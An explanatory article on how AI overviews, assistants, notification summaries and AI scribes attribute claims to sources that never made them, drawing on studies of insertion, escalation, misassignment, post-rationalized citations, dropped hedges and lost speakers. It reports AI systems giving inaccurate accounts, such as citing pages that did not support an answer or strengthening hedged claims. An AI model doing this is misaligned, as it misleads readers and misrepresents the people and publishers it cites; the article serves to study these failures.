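# How automated summaries attribute claims to sources who never made them

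## What does it mean for a summary to attribute a claim to a source that never made it?

An automated summary is a short text that a computer program writes from longer material, such as web pages, news articles, emails or the transcript of a conversation. It usually attributes its claims, meaning that it tells the reader who made them, either in words ("according to Wikipedia") or with a link. The source is the document, speaker or publication that the summary draws on or names. An attribution is false when that source did not make the claim.

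### Where automated summaries appear

The most widely seen automated summaries are AI overviews, the machine-written answers that a search engine shows above its ordinary results. Google calls its version AI Overviews, and Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, put its audience at more than 2.5 billion people a month. Google's software determines when an overview appears. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, users cannot turn the feature off, but after a search they can choose a filter that shows only links.

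An AI assistant is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Perplexity, that answers questions, often with links. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by October 2026. The University of Oxford reported that only 10% of people used assistants for news each week, up from 7%, in its Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets.

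Phones and computers also summarize what people send each other. Apple offers summaries of notifications, long emails, and transcripts of recordings that users make in its Notes and Phone apps. Meeting software summarizes calls. A conversation among several people is harder to summarize in one way than an essay by a single author, because the program has to keep track of who said what.

### How a model writes a summary, and where the links come from

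These products use a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. To summarize, it receives the source text with an instruction and writes the summary a word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation. It composes new sentences and can draw on patterns from its training as well as on the source text. This basic procedure has no step that compares the finished sentences with the source.

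Many systems add a search step. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents, then writes an answer from them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a similar design for Google's overviews, in which Google's search systems find pages and a customized Gemini model writes the answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems in which the model writes its citations along with the answer, and others in which the model writes the answer first and a separate search then looks for pages that fit it. In the second kind, a cited page may have played no part in producing the sentence beside it.

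### Insertion, escalation and misassignment

Suppose that an imaginary local newspaper, the Ferrow Courier, prints this report:

> The Ferrow bridge closed on Monday after an inspector found cracks in two supports. The town engineer, Ruth Adeyemi, said that road salt may have contributed to the damage. Colin Marsh, whose firm built the bridge, said that the town had skipped two yearly inspections. The council will publish a full report in March.

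An insertion credits a source with a claim found nowhere in it, as in "According to the Ferrow Courier, the council plans to sue Marsh's firm." The report doesn't mention a lawsuit, but the sentence is easy to believe because the council and the firm are both in the report and a lawsuit would be a natural next step in such a story.

In an escalation, the summary makes the source's claim more certain, more general or more damaging. "Ruth Adeyemi said that road salt caused the damage" is an escalation because Adeyemi said only that salt may have contributed. The summary drops two hedges, that salt's role was uncertain and that it was partial.

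In misassignment, by contrast, someone did make the claim, but the summary attributes it to the wrong person. In the sentence "Ruth Adeyemi said that the town had skipped two yearly inspections," everything after "said that" matches the newspaper word for word. But the claim came from a builder with every reason to blame the town, and Adeyemi is the town's own engineer, so the summary presents an accusation as an admission.

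A summary can also attach a claim to the wrong subject. If Ferrow has a dentist called Colin Marsh, and an overview of the dentist mentions another Colin Marsh's cracked bridge, the summary has merged two people into one. This error, called conflation, usually starts from a shared name or a similar context.

Real cases are not hard to find. In December 2024 an iPhone notification under the name of BBC News included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had never reported that he had. That was an insertion, made by Apple's summarizing software. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* also describes a notification from the previous month that contained the words "Netanyahu arrested" under the name of the New York Times. The newspaper had reported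 that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest, so this was an escalation. (The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot.)

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) give a less obvious example of misassignment in *FActScore*, for which they had the assistant Perplexity write short biographies. Its biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman predicted that his achievements would prove "as heroic as those of the characters he portrayed". The sentence came from Wikipedia, which was quoting Steve Rose, a writer for the Guardian. Because the biography omits Rose's name, his opinion reads as the biography's own statement of fact, and a reader who traced it only as far as Wikipedia might attribute it to the encyclopedia.

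Numbers can be misattributed in the same way. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, deals with experiment logs in which the same value can appear many times for different quantities. Finding a number in the log is therefore not enough to show that a paper attributes it correctly, since it may belong to another measurement.

Summarization researchers have long used a coarser division. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call an error extrinsic if it adds material from outside the document, and intrinsic if it misrepresents material from inside. They illustrate both with a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London. One model renamed him "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because "Nigel" appears nowhere in the article. Another wrote of "Former London mayor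 Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because it combines terms from the article into a false description. Insertions are extrinsic on this scheme, while escalations and misassignments are mostly intrinsic. The last two are still worth separating, because an escalation distorts what one speaker said, whereas a misassignment credits one party's statement to another.

### Checking one claim at a time

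A sentence can be partly right, such as "The bridge closed on Monday, and the town engineer, Ruth Adeyemi, said that road salt caused the damage." To judge it, a checker splits it into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked on their own. The Courier reported two of the three claims here, that the bridge closed on Monday and that Adeyemi is the town engineer. The third claim, that she said salt caused the damage, fails the check.

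Min and colleagues turned this into a score. For a text *y* and a chosen source *C*:

score(*y*) = (atomic claims in *y* that *C* supports) ÷ (all atomic claims in *y*)

The bridge sentence scores two thirds. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Weighting claims equally works poorly when an error could damage someone's reputation. A biography with 29 correct details and one invented crime would score 97%.

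Splitting a summary into separate claims can also hide a misattribution. If a checker reduces "Adeyemi said that the town had skipped two inspections" to "the town skipped two inspections", it will find those words in the Courier and may well pass them, even if Adeyemi never said so. The extracted claim has to include the speaker. In their audit of Google's overviews, Xu and colleagues required each extracted claim to state a fact about the world and not about the source itself. That is reasonable when links provide most of the attribution, but such a check is better suited to catching an insertion than a sentence credited to the wrong publication.

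### Whether it is true, and whether the source made it

People often treat these two questions as one. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides the usual test for the second. A passage *P* that a system offers as its source supports a statement *s*, read as of a particular time, if an ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*."

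Under this test, a source can "make" a claim without stating it, as long as the claim follows from what the source published. In one of their examples, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give his age, but the statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes because a reader can work it out from the dates. Which inferences count is a matter of judgement, since some need background knowledge that not every reader has.

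The test also does not settle whether *s* is true. Rashkin and colleagues left that out deliberately because they thought a source's reliability should be assessed separately. A claim is therefore unsupported if the cited source does not back it, even if the claim is true or the source does not contradict it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an overview that told readers they could buy Coachella festival tickets on a site called AXS. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, so the claim was unsupported even if AXS did sell the tickets. Another overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, which was directly contradicted by a cited page that described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

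Truth and support together give four combinations, and they wrong different people.

| | The source made the claim | The source did not make the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Wrongs nobody by misreporting | Can wrong the source |
| **False** | Can wrong the person described | Can wrong both |

People disagree about claims that are true but that the source does not support. Maynez and colleagues found that one model had added the year 2016 to its summary of the Goldsmith article. The year was correct but did not appear in the article, and the journalist's own summary had added it too. They argued that such additions are acceptable if they are accurate and improve the summary, just as a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. That seems right for a date, but it is less convincing when the summary names its source. The Ferrow council might really plan to sue, and the Courier's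 editor might know this but have promised to hold the story. A summary that credited the Courier with the news would then be accurate about the council, but it would make the editor appear to have broken that promise.

A summary can attribute a false claim correctly if the source did make it. Perplexity's biography of the film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala credited him with several debut-director awards for the film *Kick*. Wikipedia contained that statement, but a table there listed only one such award, and Min and colleagues judged the statement wrong. Perplexity had repeated its source's mistake. An extra award does little harm, but if Marsh's accusation about the skipped inspections is false, an accurate summary of it still spreads a falsehood about the town's staff.

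Jokes are hard to classify in this scheme. In 2024 an AI overview suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from that May, traced this kind of advice to sarcastic or trolling posts on discussion forums. Although the words were on the page, it is doubtful that their author was claiming anything, and a summary that presents a joke as earnest advice arguably escalates it into a claim.

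A false claim that the cited source never made can harm both the person it describes and the source. The notification about Mangione misrepresented both him and the BBC, whose spokesperson spoke of audiences trusting journalism "published in our name". The person and the source could also both complain in cases like the Keene lawsuit in the United States, which concerns an AI overview that credited Wikipedia with a claim it allegedly did not contain.

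### What words, quotation marks and links promise

To attribute a claim to a source in words ("Adeyemi said that...") is to assert that the source made that claim or one with the same meaning. A summary can paraphrase the source but can't drop a "may", because that changes the meaning. A publisher's name at the top of a notification attributes the claim in the same way, even without a verb. Apple qualified this attribution in small print. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* quotes the company's warning that summarization "may change the meaning of the original headlines". A reader glancing at a locked phone sees the publisher's name but probably not the warning.

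Quotation marks also mean that the speaker used those exact words, so even a fair paraphrase is a false quotation if it appears inside them. If a summary had put "road salt probably played some part" in quotation marks after Adeyemi's name, it would have attributed wording to her that she never used, even though the gist was right.

It is harder to tell what a link attributes to its source, because a link names no speaker and often leaves unclear how much of the preceding text the page is meant to cover. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that the links in its overviews lead to web content that "supports the information presented", and that overviews therefore generally do not "hallucinate", or make things up, in the ways that other systems might. Google's help page, however, warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises readers to click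 through and check.

Readers can check whether a cited source supports a claim by clicking the citation, but this only tests the page they open. Wallat and colleagues imagine an answer that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites two documents. One document states that fact and the other only praises Berlin's nightlife, but the two citations look alike on the screen.

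## How do summarization systems come to put words in a source's mouth?

False attributions enter at several points between the search and the finished link, and a fix at one point often doesn't prevent errors at the others. A hypothetical query shows how most of these errors can occur in a single answer.

### One query, from search to link

Suppose that someone choosing a dentist in Ferrow types "Colin Marsh Ferrow scam" into a search engine. The town has two Colin Marshes, the dentist and the man whose firm built the cracked bridge. The search software returns the dentist's own site, the Ferrow Courier's report on the bridge, and a residents' forum where someone has written, "I heard a few people say Marsh overcharged for the repair work, but who knows." The system cuts these pages into short passages and pastes the best matches into the model's instructions, next to the query. The model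 then writes:

> Yes, be careful. Colin Marsh, a dentist in Ferrow, overcharged patients for repair work.

A link to the Courier follows.

The word "scam" helped bring up the forum post and made a "yes" more likely. The post didn't specify which Marsh its writer meant, and the model applied the claim to the dentist. It left out "I heard a few people say" and "but who knows", and added "patients", a word that fits a dentist but appears on none of the pages. The link went to the Courier, perhaps because that page contains both "Colin Marsh" and "Ferrow". The article is genuine and is about a real Colin Marsh, but it doesn't mention overcharging.

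Two further mechanisms, confusion over speakers and paraphrase inside quotation marks, did not come into this answer but belong on the same list.

| Mechanism | Usual result | Would better retrieval prevent it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging parties with the same name | Misassignment | Partly | Experiments |
| Adding details from training data | Insertion | Partly | A small experiment, otherwise inferred from outputs |
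| Choosing the link after the sentence | Misassignment or insertion | Only where a separate search picks the link | Experiments |
| Dropping hedges | Escalation | No | Experiments, but the cause is unknown |
| Losing track of speakers | Misassignment | Rarely | Experiments on simple tasks, otherwise inferred |
| Paraphrasing inside quotation marks | Insertion of wording | No | Controlled tests |
| Following a leading query | Escalation or insertion | Partly | Inferred from tests on debate questions |

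### Two parties with one name

A web page about someone named Colin Marsh seldom specifies which one, because its readers already know. The name becomes ambiguous only when a search engine lists pages about different Colin Marshes together.

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, tested whether perfect retrieval would solve the problem. From Wikipedia's lists of people, places and things that share a name, they generated about 36,000 questions, and they gave models only documents that contained a right answer for one of the name's bearers. One question asked when "Senator Grundy" served in the US Senate. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, answered that he served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. The dates belong to Joseph R. Grundy and Felix Grundy, a century apart. GPT-4 separated the two senators, but across the test it gave complete answers, with every fact tied to the right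 bearer of the name, only about 38% of the time. (Many of the failures were omissions and not mergers.)

The models could find the facts when they received one document at a time, with all five scoring between 0.70 and 0.80 on a measure that rewards pairing the right answer with the right identity. When they received all the right documents at once, the best score was 0.47. Mixing in ordinary search results cut GPT-4's score further, to 0.36, so cleaner retrieval helps, but most of the difficulty remains.

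These are old models. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, 2025) made the test harder by adding irrelevant pages and planted falsehoods, and the best conventional system answered about a third of the questions fully correctly. They got better results by running a separate copy of the model on each document and having the copies compare answers, which raised accuracy on Lee and colleagues' questions by up to 11.4 percentage points. Asked for Michael Jordan's year of birth, such a system can keep both 1963, for the basketball player, and 1956, for the professor, while discarding a planted 1998.

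Some newer models don't answer an ambiguous query until someone clarifies it. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals search-connected models name, GPT-5.6 Sol did this for 66 of 105 Irish queries. Three other models answered, but some of their answers were about Ohio instead of Ireland. Company names can also be mistaken for people. Of 444 apparent mentions of individuals in the Irish answers, 212 were companies whose names look like personal names. If Marsh's building firm trades as "Colin Marsh", a summary can turn a complaint about the firm into a complaint about the man, even when there is no second Marsh.

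Checking claims one at a time will not reliably catch a summary that merges true claims about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) used 500 ambiguous names, each shared by an average of 4.6 Wikipedia subjects, to produce biographies with this error. Each claim can pass a check against a page about someone with that name, even though the whole biography doesn't fit any one person.

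Better retrieval cannot resolve which Marsh the user meant if the query lacks that information. *mimeo* (2026), a program that compiles an expert's public work, therefore first uses one search and one model call to check whether a name is ambiguous. If it is, either the user picks a candidate or the program stops.

### Details from memory, with a link attached

When the pages a model receives leave a gap, the model can fill it with something from its training. If a link follows the sentence, the reader will credit the addition to the linked page, which doesn't contain it.

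In a controlled experiment, Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, observed a model citing a document for answers that could not have come from it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple factual questions, each with one document, which was sometimes irrelevant. They instructed the model to answer from its own knowledge in that case and leave out the citation, but it sometimes cited the document anyway. Their attempt to suppress these citations involved only 13 cases, far too few to estimate how often the error happens.

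For commercial products, the evidence comes from outputs. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared 761,495 citations by ten search-connected models with the pages they cited. Most citations had either full support or none, with few partial distortions. This pattern could arise if a model wrote some sentences from the page and others from memory, or if it attached the wrong link to a sentence from another page. Likewise, the overview that sent Coachella fans to AXS could have taken the site's name from Gemini's training or from a page that Google fetched but did not cite.

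One comparison suggests that the writing stage contributes to the errors. Two Perplexity models share a search system, but 34.1% of the ordinary model's citations failed when checked against the cited page, compared with 18.0% for the version that reasons before answering. The reasoning version also cited half as often, so it may have done better partly by avoiding difficult citations. Seo and colleagues found that accuracy varied mostly between companies rather than between one company's models, and they suspect the companies' search systems are the reason. But each company also trains its own models and sets their defaults, and the comparison cannot separate these influences. Retrieving a page that contains the missing detail would prevent some insertions, as long as the model used it.

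### Links chosen after the sentence

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model produces an answer without relying on the documents and then looks for a document that seems to fit. Systems that add citations afterwards with a separate search work this way by design. Wallat and colleagues wanted to know whether it also happens when the model writes the citations itself.

Researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. The researchers took short phrases that the model had cited a document for, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents and asked the same questions again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if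 it was a random document, and 57% of the time if it was one the model had judged relevant but had not cited.

These rates lack a baseline, because a model might have cited some of the documents without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller open model, and subtracted that baseline:

effect of planting = P(cites the page | phrase planted) − P(cites the page | nothing planted)

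In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Researchers then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead, even though the Ledger passage was still available. Planting words this way moved 14.0% and 14.8% of citations on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about other web pages.

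In one version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for something else. The model cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of the new answers, but it cited the passage every time when nothing was planted, so the high rate doesn't show that the planted words attracted citations. They also concede that their main result has a more innocent explanation. Once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They had not checked by hand how often that explanation fits.

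Van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside Llama. They ran the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied internal signals from one run into the other, and measured how much each copy changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. When the question was "What is the capital of Uganda?" and the relevant document was about Kampala, copying a signal at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Signals at the answer mattered less. This suggests that the model cites largely because a name in the question matches a name in the document, through a process partly separate from the one that produces the answer. They studied only one small model on very simple questions, but matching names this way would be especially harmful when two people have the same name.

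A link chosen in this way can still be correct if the page happens to contain the claim. If the claim came from another page, the link credits the wrong source. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives a worked example about a drug recall, in which an ordinary model's summary cites one article for a passage that includes advice to patients that came from a different article. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, found the same pattern in public search assistants, which often cited an irrelevant page when a supporting one was on their own list of sources.

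Matching sentences to sources after a summary is written can pair a statement with its contradiction. *Where did you get that?* (2025), which tested automatic matching on summaries that included disaster reports, found a few such pairs, mostly because the facts had changed between reports. But of the three human judges, one marked 11 pairs as contradictions, another marked 4 and the third marked none.

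Better retrieval helps a system that searches for its links after writing, because the system is more likely to find a page that contains the claim. It would not have helped in the planting experiments, where the model had the right passage throughout.

### Lost hedges

The need to keep summaries short is at best a partial explanation for a missing "may". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings, which did not require shortening them. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. When the researchers asked for the same finding as the New York Times might report it, the range rose to 44% to 75%. The effect remained after controlling for length.

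Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Four of the five made cautious scientific sentences more certain 50% to 75% of the time. With 500 whole academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of fewer claims, 15% to 25%, but increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. A language model picked which of two texts sounded more certain. Its choices matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did, but people agreed only weakly with one another, so the percentages are approximate.

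In one example, a radiology report offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. Such changes can build up when one model's output becomes the next one's input. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

The cause is still an open question. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already "believe" and found no meaningful relationship. Models may instead have learned the confident style of science journalism, or later training may reward decisive answers.

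Some kinds of hedge are also more likely to be lost than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that shortening the transcripts tended to remove conversational expressions of doubt, while formal ones were kept more often. By that pattern, a summary would be more likely to drop the forum writer's "but who knows" than the Courier's "may have contributed".

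"Alleged" and "critics say" express doubt, but they also identify whose claim it is. In the drug recall example, the company said that an impurity came from an outside supplier, while government investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant. The model's summary mentioned an impurity "linked to a third-party solvent supplier" without saying that the claim came from the company, and it left out the investigators' finding. This made the company's defence appear to be a fact reported by the cited article, which both overstated the claim's certainty and attributed it to the wrong source. Better search would not have prevented this, because the system already had both articles.

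### Lost speakers

To attribute statements correctly, a model has to link each one to its speaker. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined how nine models make such links in ten simple tasks. One signal they use is position, roughly where in the sequence a pair of items appeared. This signal works well near the beginning and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. Two other signals, which depend on the items themselves, usually make up for this, but a remark halfway through a long meeting may still be easier to misattribute, although real meetings are much messier than these tasks.

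Meeting records are at least consistent with that account. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared a model's names for speakers in local government meetings with those recorded by human assistants. Among the mismatches it checked for invented names, 86% of the model's names appeared elsewhere in the transcript, so the model had mostly attributed one person's words to another real person.

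When one source quotes another, a summary can leave out the person doing the quoting. Suppose the Courier had printed "Marsh said, 'Adeyemi told me the supports were fine.'" A summary that reads "Adeyemi said that the supports were fine, according to the Ferrow Courier" would turn Marsh's account of a conversation into the newspaper's own report of what Adeyemi said. The Boseman biography made the same kind of error when it left out Steve Rose. The claim that these errors come from weak connections between speakers and statements is an inference from the finished text.

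Finding a better page would rarely help, since the model usually has the right page and misreads it. The way a system splits pages may matter more. The experiments on planted phrases used passages of roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words). A passage that short can easily begin with "He also said" when the man's name is in the previous passage.

### Paraphrase inside quotation marks

A model normally writes a quotation in the same way as any other sentence, so a likelier word can replace the speaker's own.

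Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, instructed 14 models to answer medical questions from clinical guidelines and to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program then searched for each quotation in the section the model cited, ignoring differences in capitalization and symbols and allowing an ellipsis in the middle. Eleven models passed at least 94% of the time. Three smaller ones did much worse, with GPT-4.1 mini at 66%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 69% and GLM-4.7 Flash at 79%. The models had the guideline text throughout, so retrieval did not cause the failures. A failed quotation attributes wording to the source that it never used, and if that wording is stronger than the original, it also makes the claim stronger.

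Exact quotations can also mislead, because they make the sentence next to them look supported even when it isn't. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 passed the check, yet the quotations fully supported only 37% of its claims. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin in pregnancy "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation beside it included only the recommendation for aspirin, not when to start. Most of these additions were probably not invented, as Opus had often quoted too little. When another model searched the sections Opus had received, it found enough further support to raise the figure to 85%. In 40 cases, however, Opus had made a recommendation stronger than the quoted words allowed.

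### Questions that invite a yes

A query such as "Colin Marsh scam" can distort an answer in two ways. It steers the search towards pages that contain the accusation, and it then becomes part of the model's instructions, where it suggests a conclusion.

The closest evidence concerns debates rather than reputations. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked public assistants 168 slanted questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained points both for and against. Among the modes designed for longer research, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 55% for GPT-5 to 95% for Copilot. GPT-5 also gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, each time agreeing with the side the wording favoured.

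Models give one-sided answers partly because they are doing what they were asked, since a person who asks why something cannot work has asked for reasons on one side. A one-sided answer can also attribute every point correctly. It is therefore a plausible inference, but still an inference, that the same bias leads to false accusations against named people. A model that leans towards "yes" has to support that answer, and it may do so by turning a complaint into a fraud or adding an accusation that no page made. A second search without the word "scam" would give the model a fairer set of pages about Marsh, but the word would still be in the question.

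## What do controlled tests find about wrong speakers, invented statements and stronger claims?

Researchers can count false attributions most easily in a controlled test, where they choose the source text, have a model summarize it and compare the summary with the original.

Error rates vary widely between tests. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, published rates of hallucination (invented or false content) range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Part of that spread arises because researchers count different things. The 1.47% comes from a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in model-written clinical notes, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. That figure is the share of sentences, not notes, with a hallucination. If the errors fell at random, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain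 at least one.

### Two speakers, one summary

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scheme for classifying errors in conversation summaries, because schemes developed from work on news articles had no category for a statement attributed to the wrong speaker. Five of its ten error types concern speakers and turns, and the other five concern what someone said within a turn.

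One example is a chat in which a person asks an AI assistant for a steak and mushroom recipe. The assistant says it is looking one up and suggests a dish with roasted beets and potato salad, and the person replies that it sounds very yummy. Half of the error types directly involve attribution.

| Error type | What a faulty summary might tell the reader | Form of false attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | The assistant found the recipe yummy | Misassignment |
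| Extrinsic conversation (invented speech) | The person asked for a side of greens | Insertion |
| Wrong linking | The dish came with roasted potato and beet salad | Misassignment of a detail |
| Changed meaning | The person asked for steak and tofu | Escalation if it exaggerates, otherwise usually insertion |
| Viewpoint distortion | The assistant began looking up a recipe | The speaker drops out |

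The remaining types are turns in the wrong order, missing turns, missing details, guesses about a speaker's identity, and outside explanations, such as adding that the person was probably hungry.

Viewpoint distortion is easy to overlook. In one example, the assistant only said that it was looking up a recipe, but the summary reports the search as something that happened. Ramnath and colleagues did not count this type in their hallucination total because it does little harm in casual chat, but they consider it a problem in settings such as a customer's conversation with a bank.

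The researchers took 200 chats between a person and an AI assistant from a public Anthropic dataset, each 4 to 20 turns long. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, was told to summarize each chat faithfully, and its summaries were two to nine sentences long. Two annotators, both full-time specialists in such summaries, checked every summary for every type of error, and the researchers settled their disagreements. The researchers dropped eight chats because the chat or its summary was low quality.

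Of the 192 summaries left, 70.3% contained at least one hallucination. Most types of hallucination each appeared in roughly 15% to 30% of summaries, and viewpoint distortion appeared in 20.8%. In 24% of summaries, Llama attributed words to the wrong speaker, put turns in the wrong order, or did both. Invented speech tended to appear at the end of a summary, where Llama often added a closing remark, while misattributed speech and changed meanings appeared mostly in the middle.

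The error rates are lower when counted by sentence, because most types of error affected only one sentence in a faulty summary. A type found in 15% to 30% of summaries affected roughly 3% to 7% of the 835 sentences. The annotators also applied a fairly strict standard to changes of meaning. But these chats were an easy test of attribution, since they had only two speakers, who took turns and were named "Human" and "Assistant". Llama still sometimes confused them.

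Ramnath and colleagues then tested whether other models could find the errors. They scored each LLM judge by averaging the share of faulty summaries it flagged and the share of sound ones it passed, so guessing would score about 50%. On wrong speakers, GPT-5 scored 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73%. On changed meanings, they scored 55% and 52%, barely better than guessing. The researchers suspect the models accept changes that their annotators marked as errors. Whatever the reason, a study that relies on an LLM judge may undercount strengthened claims in particular.

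### Meetings and medical consultations

For years, the usual automatic scores for summaries could barely detect a wrong speaker. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) shows this with a toy debate and two popular scores, ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, and BERTScore, which compares words by meaning. Both scores fell more for a harmless paraphrase than for a statement attributed to the wrong speaker. Comparing the summary with the debate one speaker at a time revealed the error.

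Human checks of meeting summaries don't yield a current error rate. *What's Wrong?* (2024) contains 169 machine-written summaries of business, academic and parliamentary meetings, with nine kinds of error marked by hand. The researchers included older models partly because those make more severe mistakes, which makes the collection useful for testing error detectors but a poor guide to the meeting software people use now.

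More evidence comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. A scribe usually starts by transcribing the recording and labeling each speaker, so it can attribute words to the wrong person before it summarizes anything. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, measured how often this happens by giving Google's NotebookLM recordings of 12 practice consultations between medical students and people trained to play a patient. An average visit had 206 speaking turns, and NotebookLM made about 15 errors over where one speaker stopped and the other began, five of which changed the meaning. It attributed 48 words per visit, or 2.2%, to the wrong speaker.

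Transcripts varied widely around the average, from 3 misattributed words in the best to 141 in the worst. People talking over each other accounted for only 16.3% of those words. A better microphone reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. NotebookLM ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash in mid-2025, when the test was done, and other products may do better or worse. In a pilot on two recordings, AssemblyAI gave 1.4% of words to the wrong speaker, NotebookLM 3.6% and Otter.ai 8.9%.

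Misattributing even a small share of the words in a transcript can cause serious errors in a medical note. If a doctor asks "Any chest pain?" and the transcript attributes those words to the patient, the note may record chest pain as a symptom. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of scribe technology, describes this kind of error as hard to spot because the finished note reads naturally. Tests that start from a clean transcript, as Ramnath and colleagues' did, cannot detect such errors.

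Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played eight acted consultations to seven commercial AI scribes and compared the resulting notes with transcripts that people had checked. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, details that contradicted the recording 8.3%, and invented details 7.8%. The typical number of invented details per consultation was between zero and one, depending on the product.

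One note described a non-smoker as a pipe smoker. Notes from four of the seven products credited the clinician with a diagnosis they had not proposed, typically a benign enlarged prostate. Four doctors rated each error's severity from 1 to 5, and 18.8% of the inventions averaged 4 or more, compared with 5.3% of the omissions. But omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of the serious errors, so a doctor who checked a note only for false statements would miss most of the errors that could hurt the patient.

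Draper and colleagues did not count wrong speakers or wrong subjects separately. An example of a wrong subject appears in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, a study in which a model rewrote psychiatrists' notes for patients to read. One note recorded in shorthand that the patient's mother visited daily and that it was "difficult for her to set boundaries", where "her" meant the patient. The rewritten note attributed the difficulty to the patient's father, who had said nothing about it.

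An AI scribe can also summarize an interpreter's words faithfully and still misreport the patient, if the interpreter made a mistake. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits with 20 scripted interpreter errors, ten in interpreting the patient and ten in interpreting the clinician. One product repeated 11 of the errors in its notes, eight from the patient's speech and three from the clinician's. The other repeated 12, ten from the patient's speech and two from the clinician's. When an error involves the patient's speech, the note attributes the interpreter's version to the patient, and checking it against the interpreter's words would not reveal the mistake.

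### When the summary claims more than the study

In tests of escalation, summaries usually attribute the claim to the right speaker but make it stronger. The largest such test is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They had ten models write 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. Two people then judged whether each text limited its conclusion to what a study had found in its participants or drew a broader one. A third person checked 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed.

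They counted three ways of going further than the source:

- A generic claim drops the numbers and limits and speaks of a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense claim turns what happened in one study into something that holds now.
- An action-guiding claim turns a finding into a recommendation, so that "patients benefited from the therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend the therapy".

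One of their examples concerns women who had diabetes during pregnancy and their later risk of type 2 diabetes.

| The study | ChatGPT-4o's summary |
|---|---|
| "each additional optimal modifiable factor was associated with an incrementally lower risk" | "every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk" |
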